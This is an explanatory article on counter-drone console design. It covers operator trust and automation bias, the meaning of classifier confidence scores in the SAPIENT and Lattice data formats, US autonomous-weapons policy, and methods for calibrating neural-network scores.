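# Operator trust, automation bias and classifier confidence in counter-drone consoles

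## What a counter-drone operator has to decide

A counter-drone console is the screen and controls an operator uses to watch objects in the air and direct sensors and weapons against drones. Military bases, airports and prisons use such systems. The software combines data from radar, radio receivers, cameras and sometimes microphones into one picture. It labels each object it tracks and often adds a confidence score, which is a number or grade. The operator then has to decide what to do about the object, sometimes within a few tens of seconds.

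Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) describe the operator's job in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, drawing on European trials of working systems. The operator checks whether a detection is a bird or a drone and whether it is friendly or unknown, tracks it from one sensor to another, judges what the pilot intends, and alerts whoever has the power to act. Because the paper keeps the systems anonymous and reports general patterns, it is more informative about operators' tasks than about their performance. The operator's checks are separate, and the label on the screen usually helps with only one of them.

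### From radar return to engagement

Suppose a small quadcopter is approaching an army base. A radar pulse hits it and returns a faint echo, which the radar compares with a threshold. Engineers set this threshold high enough to exclude most noise and low enough to catch small objects. An echo above the threshold counts as a detection. It gives a distance and a direction, and perhaps a speed, but very little information about the kind of object, so a gull could have produced the same echo.

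One detection is of little use by itself, so the software checks whether the next few echoes fit a single object moving in a plausible way. If they do, it opens a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position and movement that each new detection updates. Tracks break easily. For example, if the quadcopter drops behind a hangar, the radar may lose it and pick it up again under a new track number, and the operator may not realize that both tracks belong to the same drone.

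Classification means deciding what kind of object the track is, such as a bird, an aircraft or a particular model of drone. The software compares the track's speed, path and radar signature with patterns from earlier examples, and adds camera images or radio signals if it has them. The result might be "drone, 92%". Every sensor fails in some cases. Doroftei and colleagues note that small drones often look like birds to the sensors, and that recognition by radio can fail when a drone flies itself or transmits very little.

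Identification means deciding whose side the object is on. For crewed military aircraft, the standard tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that cooperating aircraft answer with a code. Small drones seldom carry the equipment, so a missing reply is only weak evidence that a drone is hostile. The operator can instead check for an identity signal broadcast by the drone, consult a list of authorized flights, call air traffic control or a neighboring unit, or use the camera to see what the drone is carrying.

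The operator's last decision is whether to engage the drone, which may mean jamming its radio link, shooting it down or sending an interceptor. A US military pocket guide from September 2026 condenses the whole process into four steps: detect the drone, track it and identify it as hostile or friendly, defeat it, and report it up the chain of command (reported in Nieberg, 2026, *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide from*). These steps are easy to remember in the field, but they don't include a separate step for classification, which produces most of the labels and scores on a console.

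Counter-drone systems usually detect, track and classify objects without anyone's approval, while the operator watches and corrects errors. Under US joint air defense doctrine, commanders can delegate the authority to assign an identity separately from the authority to engage. An operator may hold both, or may be able to mark a track hostile but still need a superior's permission to fire.

Civilian operators in Europe usually have less power than that. The European Union has no single law on countering drones, and Doroftei and colleagues explain that most member states allow authorized detection but reserve jamming and shooting for the military or specialized police. An airport operator's main decision is therefore often whether to raise the alarm, and with whom. Acting on a wrong label may close a runway at an airport or bring down a friendly aircraft at a military base.

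### Why "drone, 92%" does not mean "hostile, 92%"

The 92% refers to the kind of object. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the labels are right, about 92 of every 100 tracks with this label and score are drones. How many of those 92 are hostile depends on who is flying near the base that evening, which could be the base's own reconnaissance team, the police, a surveyor, a hobbyist who has not read the notices, or an attacker. At the same score, the hostile share may be close to zero on a base that tests its own drones and close to one on a front line where friendly units have grounded theirs.

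Even if a classifier always named a drone's model correctly, the operator might still not know whose drone it was. Both armies in Ukraine, for example, have flown the same models of commercial quadcopter.

A drone's behavior gives the operator some evidence from which to infer the pilot's intent. A drone that circles a fuel depot deserves more suspicion than one that follows a road past the fence. But the operator can still mistake a harmless drone for a hostile one, or the reverse, because a drone that a hobbyist has lost control of may follow the same path as an attacker's.

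Military map symbols show an object's kind and its identity separately. In the US standard, MIL-STD-2525, and its NATO counterpart, APP-6, an icon in the middle shows the kind of object, while the shape and color of the frame around it show its identity. There are seven standard identities.

| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track and could not identify it |
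| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, judging by its characteristics, behavior or origin |
| Friend | Belongs to one's own or allied forces |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes one's own forces |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile, judging by its characteristics, behavior or origin |
| Hostile | Declared to be an opponent's, or a threat because of its behavior |

These identities do not form a scale of probability. "Pending" and "unknown" differ in how much work someone has done on the track, and a track can stay unknown even after a lot of work. No identity carries permission to fire, which depends on the rules of engagement and on who holds engagement authority. A console that shows "drone, 92%" inside a red hostile frame therefore displays two judgments, possibly from different sources, and the 92% applies only to the judgment that the object is a drone.

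### Three things called confidence

People who work with these systems use the word "confidence" for at least three things. The classifier's confidence score is an output about one track. The operator's self-confidence is how sure they feel about their own reading of that track. Trust in the system is an attitude toward the equipment as a whole, which the operator already has from training, past shifts and what colleagues have told them.

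The classifier's confidence score, the operator's confidence in their own judgment and the operator's trust in the system can differ. An operator may see a 92% score for a drone, feel nearly certain from the camera picture that the object is a gull, and still trust the system in general. Another may be unsure about everything on the screen and about their own reading of it.

Trust also differs from reliance, which is what the operator does with the system's output. Researchers can ask operators how much they trust a system, but they have to observe behavior to measure reliance. An operator may follow a classifier they distrust because there is no time to check it, or overrule one they trust because the camera shows a bird. So high trust reported in a survey is poor evidence that operators would follow a wrong label.

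Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, sort the influences on trust and reliance into three groups. User factors include experience and confidence in oneself and in the system. Technical factors include the ways the system fails and how it presents information. Organizational factors include procedures, training and oversight. Time pressure, workload and stress can strengthen or weaken all of these. The confidence score is one small technical factor, so improving it alone may change trust and reliance less than its designers hope.

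### Following advice, rejecting it and getting none

Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define its two forms as errors of commission, when a person follows incorrect directions from the automation, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated recommendations in favor of one's own judgment, which people do even with evidence that the algorithm would be more reliable (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). These definitions come from research on automation in general, but they fit a counter-drone console well enough.

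Whenever the system does give advice, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows it** | Justified reliance: the console labels a quadcopter "drone" and the operator treats it as one | Error of commission: the console labels a quadcopter "bird" and the operator lets it pass |
| **The operator rejects it** | Mistaken rejection: the console labels a quadcopter "drone", but the operator takes it for a gull | Justified rejection: the console labels a gull "drone", but the operator checks the camera and holds fire |

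The table records what happened but not why. Following a very accurate system can be sensible even though it will occasionally lead the operator into a mistake. To show automation bias, a researcher needs evidence that the operator relied on the system more than its accuracy and the available time justified. Similarly, one mistaken rejection isn't enough to show aversion, because it may be bad luck.

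It also matters which question the advice concerned. Suppose the console correctly labels a track "drone", the operator takes that to mean "enemy drone", and the object belongs to a friendly unit. The case seems to belong in the top left cell, because the classification was right and the operator believed it, yet the result is friendly fire (an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake). The operator wrongly inferred which side the object was on from what kind of object it was, and the classifier had given no advice about sides. An investigator who checks only whether the software was right would miss this error.

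An operator can err by following a wrong label or by rejecting a correct one, and either error can lead to shooting or to holding fire. Following a wrong "bird" label lets an attacker through. Following a wrong "hostile" label may kill a friendly pilot, as may rejecting a correct "friend" label. Making operators more skeptical of the labels would reduce some of these errors and increase others.

Errors of omission fall outside the table because there is no advice to follow or reject. The radar may have missed the drone, or the software may have filed it among low-priority tracks without raising an alert. An operator makes an error of omission when they would have noticed the drone by looking at the camera or out of the window, but did not look because the console showed no alert. If nobody could have seen the drone, the sensors failed and the operator's reliance on the console had little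 to do with it. Omissions are hard to study in the field because someone has to establish later that the drone was there and that the operator could have found it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that automation bias and algorithm aversion are not simply opposite ends of one scale. In their view, strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but a person free of automation bias need not be averse, since they may simply use the system well. That seems right for a person's general attitude, but an operator who accepts every score above 90% and ignores every score below 60% could easily make both kinds of error in a single shift, accepting a wrong classification because its score is high and dismissing a correct one because its score is low.

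The table also leaves out delay. An operator may correctly accept a correct label, but too late. Doroftei and colleagues list distrust of automation and excessive checking among the causes of slow decisions.

### What US policy requires

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each use of force, although commentators and officials often say it does. The main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force, but it does not define "appropriate".

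How much the operator has to decide depends on the type of weapon. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the policy allows software to find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones selected and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to select. An operator could meet that condition by clicking on whatever the software had marked hostile, without adding any judgment of their own.

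An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has switched it on, and the operator can step in to stop it. If the operator hesitates over a doubtful label, the weapon may shoot, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon would hold fire.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of the exemptions are important for drone defense. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed installations against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The other covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which seem to include many jammers. Weapons exempted in either way are still subject to the rule on human judgment.

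The Department of Defense requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by clearly showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can do, and make sure they understand its limits under realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

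The directive's definition of failure includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, spoofing and decoys. Under the directive, reducing unintended engagements does not mean never engaging, so in the table's terms the policy covers mistaken rejections as well as errors of commission.

The directive's text may be changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to June 5, which put the deadline at September 3. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether a new version has replaced it.

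The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, published a general handbook in July 2026. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, the handbook distinguishes automation, which handles routine tasks, from autonomy, which is constrained by rules of engagement, risk to civilians and legal accountability. It describes autonomy as likely to have more latitude in combat than in homeland defense. The task force's September pocket guide "is not a substitute for doctrine" (quoted in Nieberg). A November Pentagon memo, covered in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), is meant to speed up approval for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

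The interface conditions in Directive 3000.09 do not mention confidence scores. That leaves the people who write the technical specifications and run the trials to decide whether a console shows one, what scale it uses, and what evidence must support it.

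## What specifications and field trials show about the console

Outsiders can learn about counter-drone consoles from message standards, software developer documentation and trial reports. Armed forces and manufacturers keep most fielded military consoles out of public view, so these sources show more about what information could reach an operator than about what any particular operator sees.

### SAPIENT and its standing in NATO

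The most useful public specification is SAPIENT, short for Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology. The UK Ministry of Defence developed it to set a common message format, so that sensors, jammers and weapons from different makers could work in one system. Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, explains alongside the message definitions on GitHub that a SAPIENT sensor processes its own data and normally transmits conclusions, not raw measurements. If a radar's software mistakes a gull for a quadcopter, the radar usually doesn't send the echo that might have revealed the mistake.

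The British Standards Institution (BSI) took over publication of SAPIENT in 2023, under the name BSI Flex 335. Version 2.0 followed on March 31, 2024, according to the UK government's *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard* (2024). A BSI Flex is a specification that BSI expects to revise often, not a full British Standard.

Savage (2023), in *NATO to adopt SAPIENT as C-UAS standard*, reported that NATO planned a formal standardization agreement, which 14 countries would have to approve. NATO has since turned to a standardization recommendation, or STANREC, which leaves each country free to decide whether to use it. The British government's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, still says NATO "will be adopting" SAPIENT as the basis of a recommendation. Buyers are already asking for it. *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025), a tender notice from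 NATO's communications agency, NCIA, lists "STANREC 4869 SAPIENT" as an example of the interoperability the agency wants from vehicle-mounted systems, and the trade outlet Defence Online (2026) describes compliance as a de facto requirement across allied procurement. Britain's Ministry of Defence has adopted SAPIENT as its own counter-drone standard.

### The scores in a SAPIENT message

The *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) sets out version 7 of the specification, the government text that preceded the BSI editions. The field names and scales below are from that version, so an engineer should check them against the current BSI text.

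When a sensor joins the network, it first sends a registration message that lists the classes of object it can recognize and may include performance figures, such as a false alarm rate. The sensor also declares how it will report class confidence, unless it provides none. In "single class" mode it gives a score only for the most likely class, and in "multiple class" mode it gives a score for every class.

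After that, the sensor sends a detection report each time it detects something. Every report must contain an identifier for the object and a location, but classification and all confidence scores are optional. A full set of messages about one drone could contain six kinds of score.

| Score | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Detection confidence | The probability that the sensor has detected a real object, where 0 is low confidence and 1 is certain |
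| Track confidence | A probability attached to the track, with no further definition |
| Class confidence | The probability that the object belongs to a broad class, such as "air vehicle" |
| Sub-class confidence | The probability that it belongs to a narrower class, such as a rotary-wing drone |
| Behavior confidence | The probability that it is doing something, such as loitering |
| Alert confidence | A number from 0 to 1 attached to an alert, with no statement of what it is the probability of |

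A console that shows "drone, 92%" could be reporting almost any of these. A detection confidence of 0.92 would mean that something is probably there, which is a much weaker claim than a sub-class confidence of 0.92 for a rotary-wing drone. Behavior confidence also depends on how the object is classified. In an example from Marshall and colleagues, an object is a person with probability 0.6 and an animal with probability 0.3, and any behavior score is conditional on the object being a person. If the sensor adds "running, 0.8", the probability of a running person is 0.6 times 0.8, or 0.48. An operator who saw only "running, 80%" could not work this out.

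The document calls most of these numbers probabilities, but the message format can't ensure that they are. Detection reports don't record whether the manufacturer has tested the scores against real outcomes.

The class list puts drones under "air vehicle", next to crewed aircraft, and birds under "animal". Telling drones from birds, the hardest distinction for a counter-drone sensor, therefore means choosing between two top-level classes, and a sensor in single-class mode will report only one of them. A radio receiver may put the same drone in a third class, because the list has "UAV transmitter" under "EM transmitter". A sensor should use "unknown" to mean "I am certain this is an unknown class", not that it cannot tell the class. On a military map symbol, "unknown" refers to whose side the object is on, and a console could show both uses of the word on the same track.

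The detection report has no dedicated field for friend, neutral or hostile, so the identity on the screen has to come from another source. The class list does divide drones into "commercial" and "military", but where armies fly commercial quadcopters, an operator who reads "commercial" as "harmless" or "military" as "enemy" could be wrong.

### One quadcopter, from sensor to screen

In the earlier example of the small quadcopter approaching an army base, a radar, a camera and a radio receiver might all report using SAPIENT. The numbers here are invented, but the fields and settings come from the specification.

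If a radar picks up a weak echo, its software might give a probability of 0.55 that the object is an air vehicle and 0.45 that it is an animal. In multiple-class mode, the radar would send both numbers, and anyone receiving them could see that an animal, such as a bird, was nearly as likely. In single-class mode, it would send only "air vehicle, 0.55", which doesn't show whether the remaining 0.45 belongs to one other class or is spread over a dozen. The operator would probably want to know, because if there were only one likely alternative, a look through the camera could settle the question.

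The radar may never send the report. The fusion software, which combines reports from all the sensors, can raise or lower a sensor's detection and classification thresholds. It can also limit the reports from a region to certain classes, or to those above a given confidence. A filter set at 0.6 to keep gulls off the screen would also remove the quadcopter. The operator would then see an empty patch of sky and couldn't tell from the screen whether the radar had found nothing or had found something and not reported it.

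These thresholds are hard to compare across sensors. Marshall and colleagues provide settings such as "low", "medium", "high" and "auto", which each sensor translates into its own internal values. They chose this design so that the central software would not have to manage the inner workings of every sensor. As a result, "medium" on one maker's radar may let through far more weak detections than "medium" on another's.

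If the report gets through, the fusion software has to determine whether the radar's "air vehicle", the camera's "bird, 0.6" and the receiver's "UAV transmitter" describe one object or several. SAPIENT does not prescribe how. The British guidance page presents this as a benefit, since suppliers can protect their own algorithms while exchanging information in a common format. However, two compliant fusion products could also produce different labels and scores from identical messages.

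The 2023 document requires classes to conform to the list in its appendix, although elsewhere the list is described as not a binding part of the specification. Version 2.0 allowed sensors to define their classes at run time, so that equipment of any kind could join a network. One sensor might then report "small UAS" and another "multirotor". Somebody has to decide whether the first includes the second, and whether a score of 0.8 for the broader class supports any score for the narrower one. If the mapping is wrong, the fused label can be wrong even when both sensors are right.

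The fused track then goes back to a central database, which the console draws on. Under the 2023 specification, the screen may show output from the fusion software, the individual sensors, or both. The fused report can include a list of the detections behind it, which a designer could use to show the operator the evidence. The list identifies each contributing sensor but has no field for how much weight the fusion software gave it.

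Sensors send some of the information an operator needs to judge a score in regular status reports, separately from the score itself. In these reports, a camera can report that poor light has degraded its performance, or a sensor can report rain that might affect nearby sensors. A score of 0.9 from a camera in fog may deserve different treatment from the same score in clear weather. If the console shows sensor status only on a maintenance page, the operator may not connect it to the score in time.

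The fusion software can send the operator alerts with three optional fields: a priority (low, medium or high), a ranking from 0 to 1 and a confidence from 0 to 1. Marshall and colleagues do not define what the confidence refers to. It could be the probability that the object is real, that it is a drone, or that it poses a threat. Suppliers could reasonably choose different definitions, so the number's meaning could change when an operator moves from one console to another.

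The document's sample messages show how easily a sensor's reports can contradict its registered capabilities. In the sample registration, a camera lists "human" as the only class it can recognize, with "male" and "female" below it. In the sample detection report, the same camera reports an "air vehicle" with a confidence of 1. The samples are meant to illustrate the format, and readers shouldn't infer too much from them. But a report like this would look normal on a screen, and an operator who saw "air vehicle, 100%" still wouldn't know whether the object was a quadcopter or a crewed helicopter.

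### What the interoperability trials test

NATO tests whether counter-drone systems work together at an annual exercise in the Netherlands. At the 2023 event, Savage reported, companies used SAPIENT to feed sensor data into 12 command-and-control applications. According to NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026), the 2026 event included more than 60 commercial systems and 40 command-and-control applications, with about 300 participants. The main criteria included track stability, the connection between sensors and command software, identification performance, and how well the chain from detection to engagement worked against representative drones.

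NCIA's list has no measure of the operator. An exercise of this kind can show that a console receives and displays a radar's message, but not whether the operator reads the score correctly or whether 0.8 from one company's radar means the same as 0.8 from another's.

The same limit applies to a trial in Romania in April 2026, where Cambridge Pixel, a British company, supplied the tracking software and operator display for a counter-drone system that combined radar and cameras through SAPIENT. About 500 military personnel and specialists took part in the exercise. Defence Online's account, which reads much like a company announcement, calls the demonstration successful but gives no detection rates, error rates or results for operators. Nick Booth, a product manager at the company, said that laboratory claims and datasheets are no substitute for testing in realistic conditions with several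 vendors' sensors. He is surely right, and operators need to be tested in realistic conditions as much as sensors do.

### Lattice and the American approach

In 2026 JIATF-401 chose Lattice, made by the American defense company Anduril, as its common command software. Anduril promotes Lattice as an open platform for combining other manufacturers' sensors and weapons in one picture. A common console can spread one set of display conventions, good or bad, to operators at many sites.

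Anduril publishes documentation for developers who want to connect their own equipment. In 2025, it described each object as an "entity", a record with separate components for different kinds of information. One component held the platform type and, where available, the specific model. Another held what Anduril calls "disposition", with values such as friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, suspicious, hostile and unknown. The data format therefore separated classification from identification, much as military map symbols do.

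The uncertainty data in that version mostly concerned position. A developer could attach an error ellipse (an area that contains the object with a stated probability) and a track quality score from 0 to 15. Neither gives the probability that the object is a drone, and the component for platform type had no standard field for that probability. Developers might send class scores another way, and the screens that Anduril supplies to the military may well display them. The documentation describes the data behind the screen, so we can't tell from it what operators see.

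Lattice had a standard place for identity but none for a class score, the reverse of the 2023 version of SAPIENT. An engineer who connects a SAPIENT radar to Lattice therefore has to decide what to do with the radar's "air vehicle, 0.55". If the score is dropped, the operator may see an aircraft symbol with no indication that a bird was almost as likely.

The US and British governments have signed a declaration on common data standards for counter-drone equipment, and JIATF-401 is leading the effort. C-UAS Hub's *US and UK sign declaration to standardize counter-drone data systems* reports that systems entering the task force's marketplace will be expected to comply. Matt Ross, the director of JIATF-401, called the lack of common standards "a significant barrier" to integrating the best technology. The report does not identify the standards, so it is unclear whether they will cover what confidence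 scores mean or only how messages are formatted.

### What evaluators saw on working consoles

The best public source on the screen itself is the 2026 paper by Doroftei and colleagues. It draws on COURAGEOUS, a European Union project that developed standard tests for counter-drone systems, on that project's successor, and on the team's earlier work with simulated and operational systems. The evaluators saw several vendors' products in use, which few outside researchers have done.

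They recommend a screen in three layers. The map, tracks and alerts are always visible, camera, radar and radio panels open when the operator needs them, and the third layer holds logs and settings. Much of their advice is about what to put on the first layer, and they give uncertainty high priority. They report that operators found simple confidence badges on the main view easier to interpret than numeric fields hidden elsewhere, and that shapes around a track showing how uncertain its position is also worked well.

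This finding does not separate the effect of a simpler format from that of greater visibility, because the badge was both simpler than the hidden number and visible on the main view. Operators may have done better because they no longer had to open a menu, in which case a plain "92%" on the map might have worked just as well. A badge also discards information. If "medium" covers 0.6 to 0.8, tracks at 0.61 and 0.79 look identical, and a tiny change at the boundary looks like a jump. Separating these effects requires controlled comparisons of display formats.

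Some of the interfaces showed small bars for how much each sensor contributed to the fused assessment. Doroftei and colleagues think the bars help operators judge how reliable the assessment is. For the quadcopter near the base, a long radar bar and no camera bar would show the operator that nobody has yet confirmed the object visually. But two long bars could mislead operators by looking like independent confirmation. If the radar cued the camera and the software expected to find a drone there, the camera's detection is weaker evidence than it appears. SAPIENT's list of contributing detections also includes no weights, so the fusion software would have to supply the bar lengths some other way.

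Track freshness is easier to support because every SAPIENT message has a time stamp, which lets a console work out how old the latest detection is. The evaluators describe halos and colors that gradually fade as the data gets older. They also favor a thin timeline for each track, showing when the system detected the object, lost it and found it again. After an interruption, an operator can then see that the quadcopter vanished behind the hangar eight seconds ago and that its position on the map is a guess. A high classification score does not prevent an operator from mistaking an old position for a current one, because the label can be right while the position is out of date.

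Doroftei and colleagues recommend that a console make severe, high-confidence alerts stand out and keep alerts that are low in either severity or confidence unobtrusive. They also recommend grouping alerts that arrive close together, limiting repeats from the same track, and recording why an operator dismissed an alert. These measures are meant to protect the operator's attention, and some filtering is unavoidable when dozens of birds and aircraft are in view.

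Severe but uncertain alerts are the difficult case. A faint object heading straight for a fuel depot may have a low certainty score because the drone is small and flies low. Under the rule as stated, low certainty alone is enough to keep the alert quiet. The operator might then miss an attacker that a glance at the camera would have revealed, an error of omission that the alert policy helped to cause. A designer could avoid this by letting severe but uncertain tracks trigger a request to check the camera, without sounding the full alarm. The paper's other recommendations would make this check quick. Selecting a track should point the camera at it in one action, and each high-priority alert should come with a recent image, the track's history and any radio identification in one place.

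The paper also covers cases where the software changes a classification, for example from "bird" to "drone". When the console gave a short reason, such as which sensor or feature drove the change, operators "calibrated trust more accurately and second‑guessed less". This is plausible, because a bare change of label makes the software look erratic, whereas "camera now shows rotors" gives the operator something to check. But second-guessing less is an improvement only when the new label is right. A well-worded reason for a wrong label could make an operator more likely to accept it, and the paper does not separate correct changes from wrong ones.

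Doroftei and colleagues write that quick camera cueing and combined evidence had clear, measurable effects, but they give no participant counts, effect sizes or error rates for any of these findings. The systems are also anonymous, so a reader can't tell how many systems showed a given pattern, or whether the operators were soldiers, police officers or the vendors' staff. The paper is good evidence that these design problems occur on real consoles and that experienced evaluators think certain remedies help, but it is weak evidence for how much any single remedy helps. It cannot show that a confidence badge reduces mistaken engagements.

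### Measuring the operator as well as the sensor

Doroftei and colleagues argue that evaluators should test the interface as rigorously as they test the sensors, and they propose five measures.

| Measure | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Time to alert acknowledgement | The delay between an alert and the operator's acknowledgement |
| Time to camera tracking | The delay between selecting a track and having a sensor view of the target |
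| Time to verification | The delay between the first alert and a verified decision that the object is benign or a threat |
| False alarm rate | How well the interface and its alert policy prevent overload |
| Continuity under load | How many tracks the system can handle at once before the interface becomes too slow |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly different list, with "alert hygiene" in place of the false alarm rate and an extra measure for how complete the bundle of evidence is, so the set is evidently not yet final. The paper reports that its indicators discriminated well in field trials and bench tests, again without figures.

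Three of the five metrics measure the operator's speed. Seconds matter in this job, but an operator who accepted every label without looking would do very well on all three. Time to verification comes closest to measuring judgment because it ends with a decision, but it doesn't measure whether the decision was correct. The false alarm rate includes the system's bad alerts, but not how many of them the operator believed.

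A test of reliance would also need to count how often operators followed a wrong label and how often they rejected a right one. Field trials are well suited to this because the organizers fly the drones and so know what many of the tracks are. They could let the classifier make its own mistakes, or insert a few deliberately, and compare each operator's decision with what the track actually was. They would also have to record what the console displayed at the time of the decision, including the score. The evaluators already recommend synchronized recordings of the sensor feeds, the system's actions and the operator's actions, which would cover most of what the test needs.

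## What probability theory says a confidence score is worth

A SAPIENT message can carry "drone, 0.95" whether or not labels with that score are right 95% of the time. Even if they are, an operator deciding whether to act on the number also needs to know how common drones are among the tracks at that site, how many of those drones are hostile, and how bad a wrong engagement would be compared with a missed attack.

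### How a classifier produces its score

Many drone classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. The network's last layer produces a raw number, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With illustrative logits of 4 for "drone", 1 for "bird" and 0 for "aircraft", the results are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the console shows "drone, 94%".

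Any three logits would give positive numbers that add up to 1, so these scores would look like probabilities even if the network were badly trained. The scores also cover only the classes in the training data, so a weather balloon's total would still be divided among drone, bird and aircraft.

Camera software may also combine two scores into one. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a drone detector, built from an ordinary and a thermal camera, that ranks detections by the product of two scores, one for whether any object is there and one for whether it is a drone. A middling product could mean that the object is faint or that it looks like a bird, and the operator would want to respond differently to each.

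Training also tends to push scores too high. The usual training penalty depends on how much probability the network gave to the correct label. Even after a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can reduce the penalty by moving its scores closer to 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, saw this happen with a standard set of small photographs. Late in training, the network's error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. An older five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but a 110-layer network was more accurate and much too confident. Overconfidence was associated with larger networks and weaker safeguards against overfitting, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

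### Measuring and correcting calibration

Engineers check a classifier's calibration with a reliability diagram. They take tracks whose true class they know, sort them into bins by confidence score, and plot the share of correct labels in each bin against the bin's average score. The points lie along the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the tracks:

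ECE = sum over bins of (tracks in bin / all tracks) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose 800 of 1,000 tracks have scores averaging 0.95 and 88% of their labels are right, while the other 200 average 0.60 and 50% are right. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.07 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.076.

Because ECE is an average, it can hide a serious fault in a small group. If 990 tracks have a gap of 0.01 and ten night-time tracks have a gap of 0.60, the ECE is only about 0.016. Guo and colleagues therefore also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. The choice of bins affects both measures. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that small test sets make ECE unreliable. They also use the Brier score, the average squared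 difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, which needs no bins and also reflects accuracy.

The anti-drone camera study shows how much ECE depends on the test data. Suttorp and colleagues report an ECE of 0.057 on their test set, but every method they tried had an ECE of at least 0.141 on the sequences with the hardest thermal crossover, where a drone is about as warm as its background and fades from the thermal image. The test set also had about 73 frames with a drone for every frame without one. A program that ignored the pictures and reported "drone, 98.6%" every time would have had an ECE of almost zero on those frames, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score distinguishes drones from anything else.

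The most common fix is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide all the logits by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples held back from training. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains that the best temperature is usually above 1 because networks are usually overconfident. A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme. With a temperature of 2, the illustrative logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and "drone, 94%" becomes "drone, 74%".

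Temperature scaling leaves the top label, such as "drone", unchanged, so it doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. It was often the most effective of the methods that Guo and colleagues tried, and it takes almost no computation. But it applies the same temperature to every track, so if a classifier is overconfident about distant objects and underconfident about near ones, the correction will be a compromise between the two. The method also assumes that the held-back examples used to set the temperature resemble what the sensor will detect in use.

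### When the field differs from the training data

That assumption often fails. A manufacturer may calibrate a radar over flat farmland in summer, and a customer may then install it beside a harbor full of gulls. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that calibration can degrade after such a change even where accuracy partly holds up. An acceptance test that counts only correct labels could miss this degradation.

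A ranking of products by accuracy wouldn't reveal how well calibrated their confidence scores are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image classifiers, compared how models ranked when trained on 75% of the data and on 1% of it. The two accuracy rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between the calibration rankings was only 0.28. This matters to buyers of counter-drone systems because they may have few recordings of a new enemy drone to train on.

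Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, with 420 models on eight image tasks and real changes such as new hospital scanners and new geographic locations. Adding unrelated pictures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary examples, made single models' scores more reliable after a change but often less reliable on familiar data. Averaging several models helped in both settings, as did starting from a large pretrained model, so the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues saw in 2017 isn't equally bad in every current system. None of the tasks involved drones, so the study's numbers may not carry over to counter-drone equipment, but it is a good source of methods to try.

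A system can also look better than it is when its training and test data share recordings, even if the site stays the same. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, tested software that detects drones by sound, using a public dataset of short clips cut from longer recordings. A random split puts clips from the same recording into both the training and the test data. When Shulman kept each recording on one side of the split, the share of drones that a simple classifier found at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 93.7% to 87.5%, so the share it missed roughly doubled. Confidence scores calibrated on randomly split clips may be too high for the same reason.

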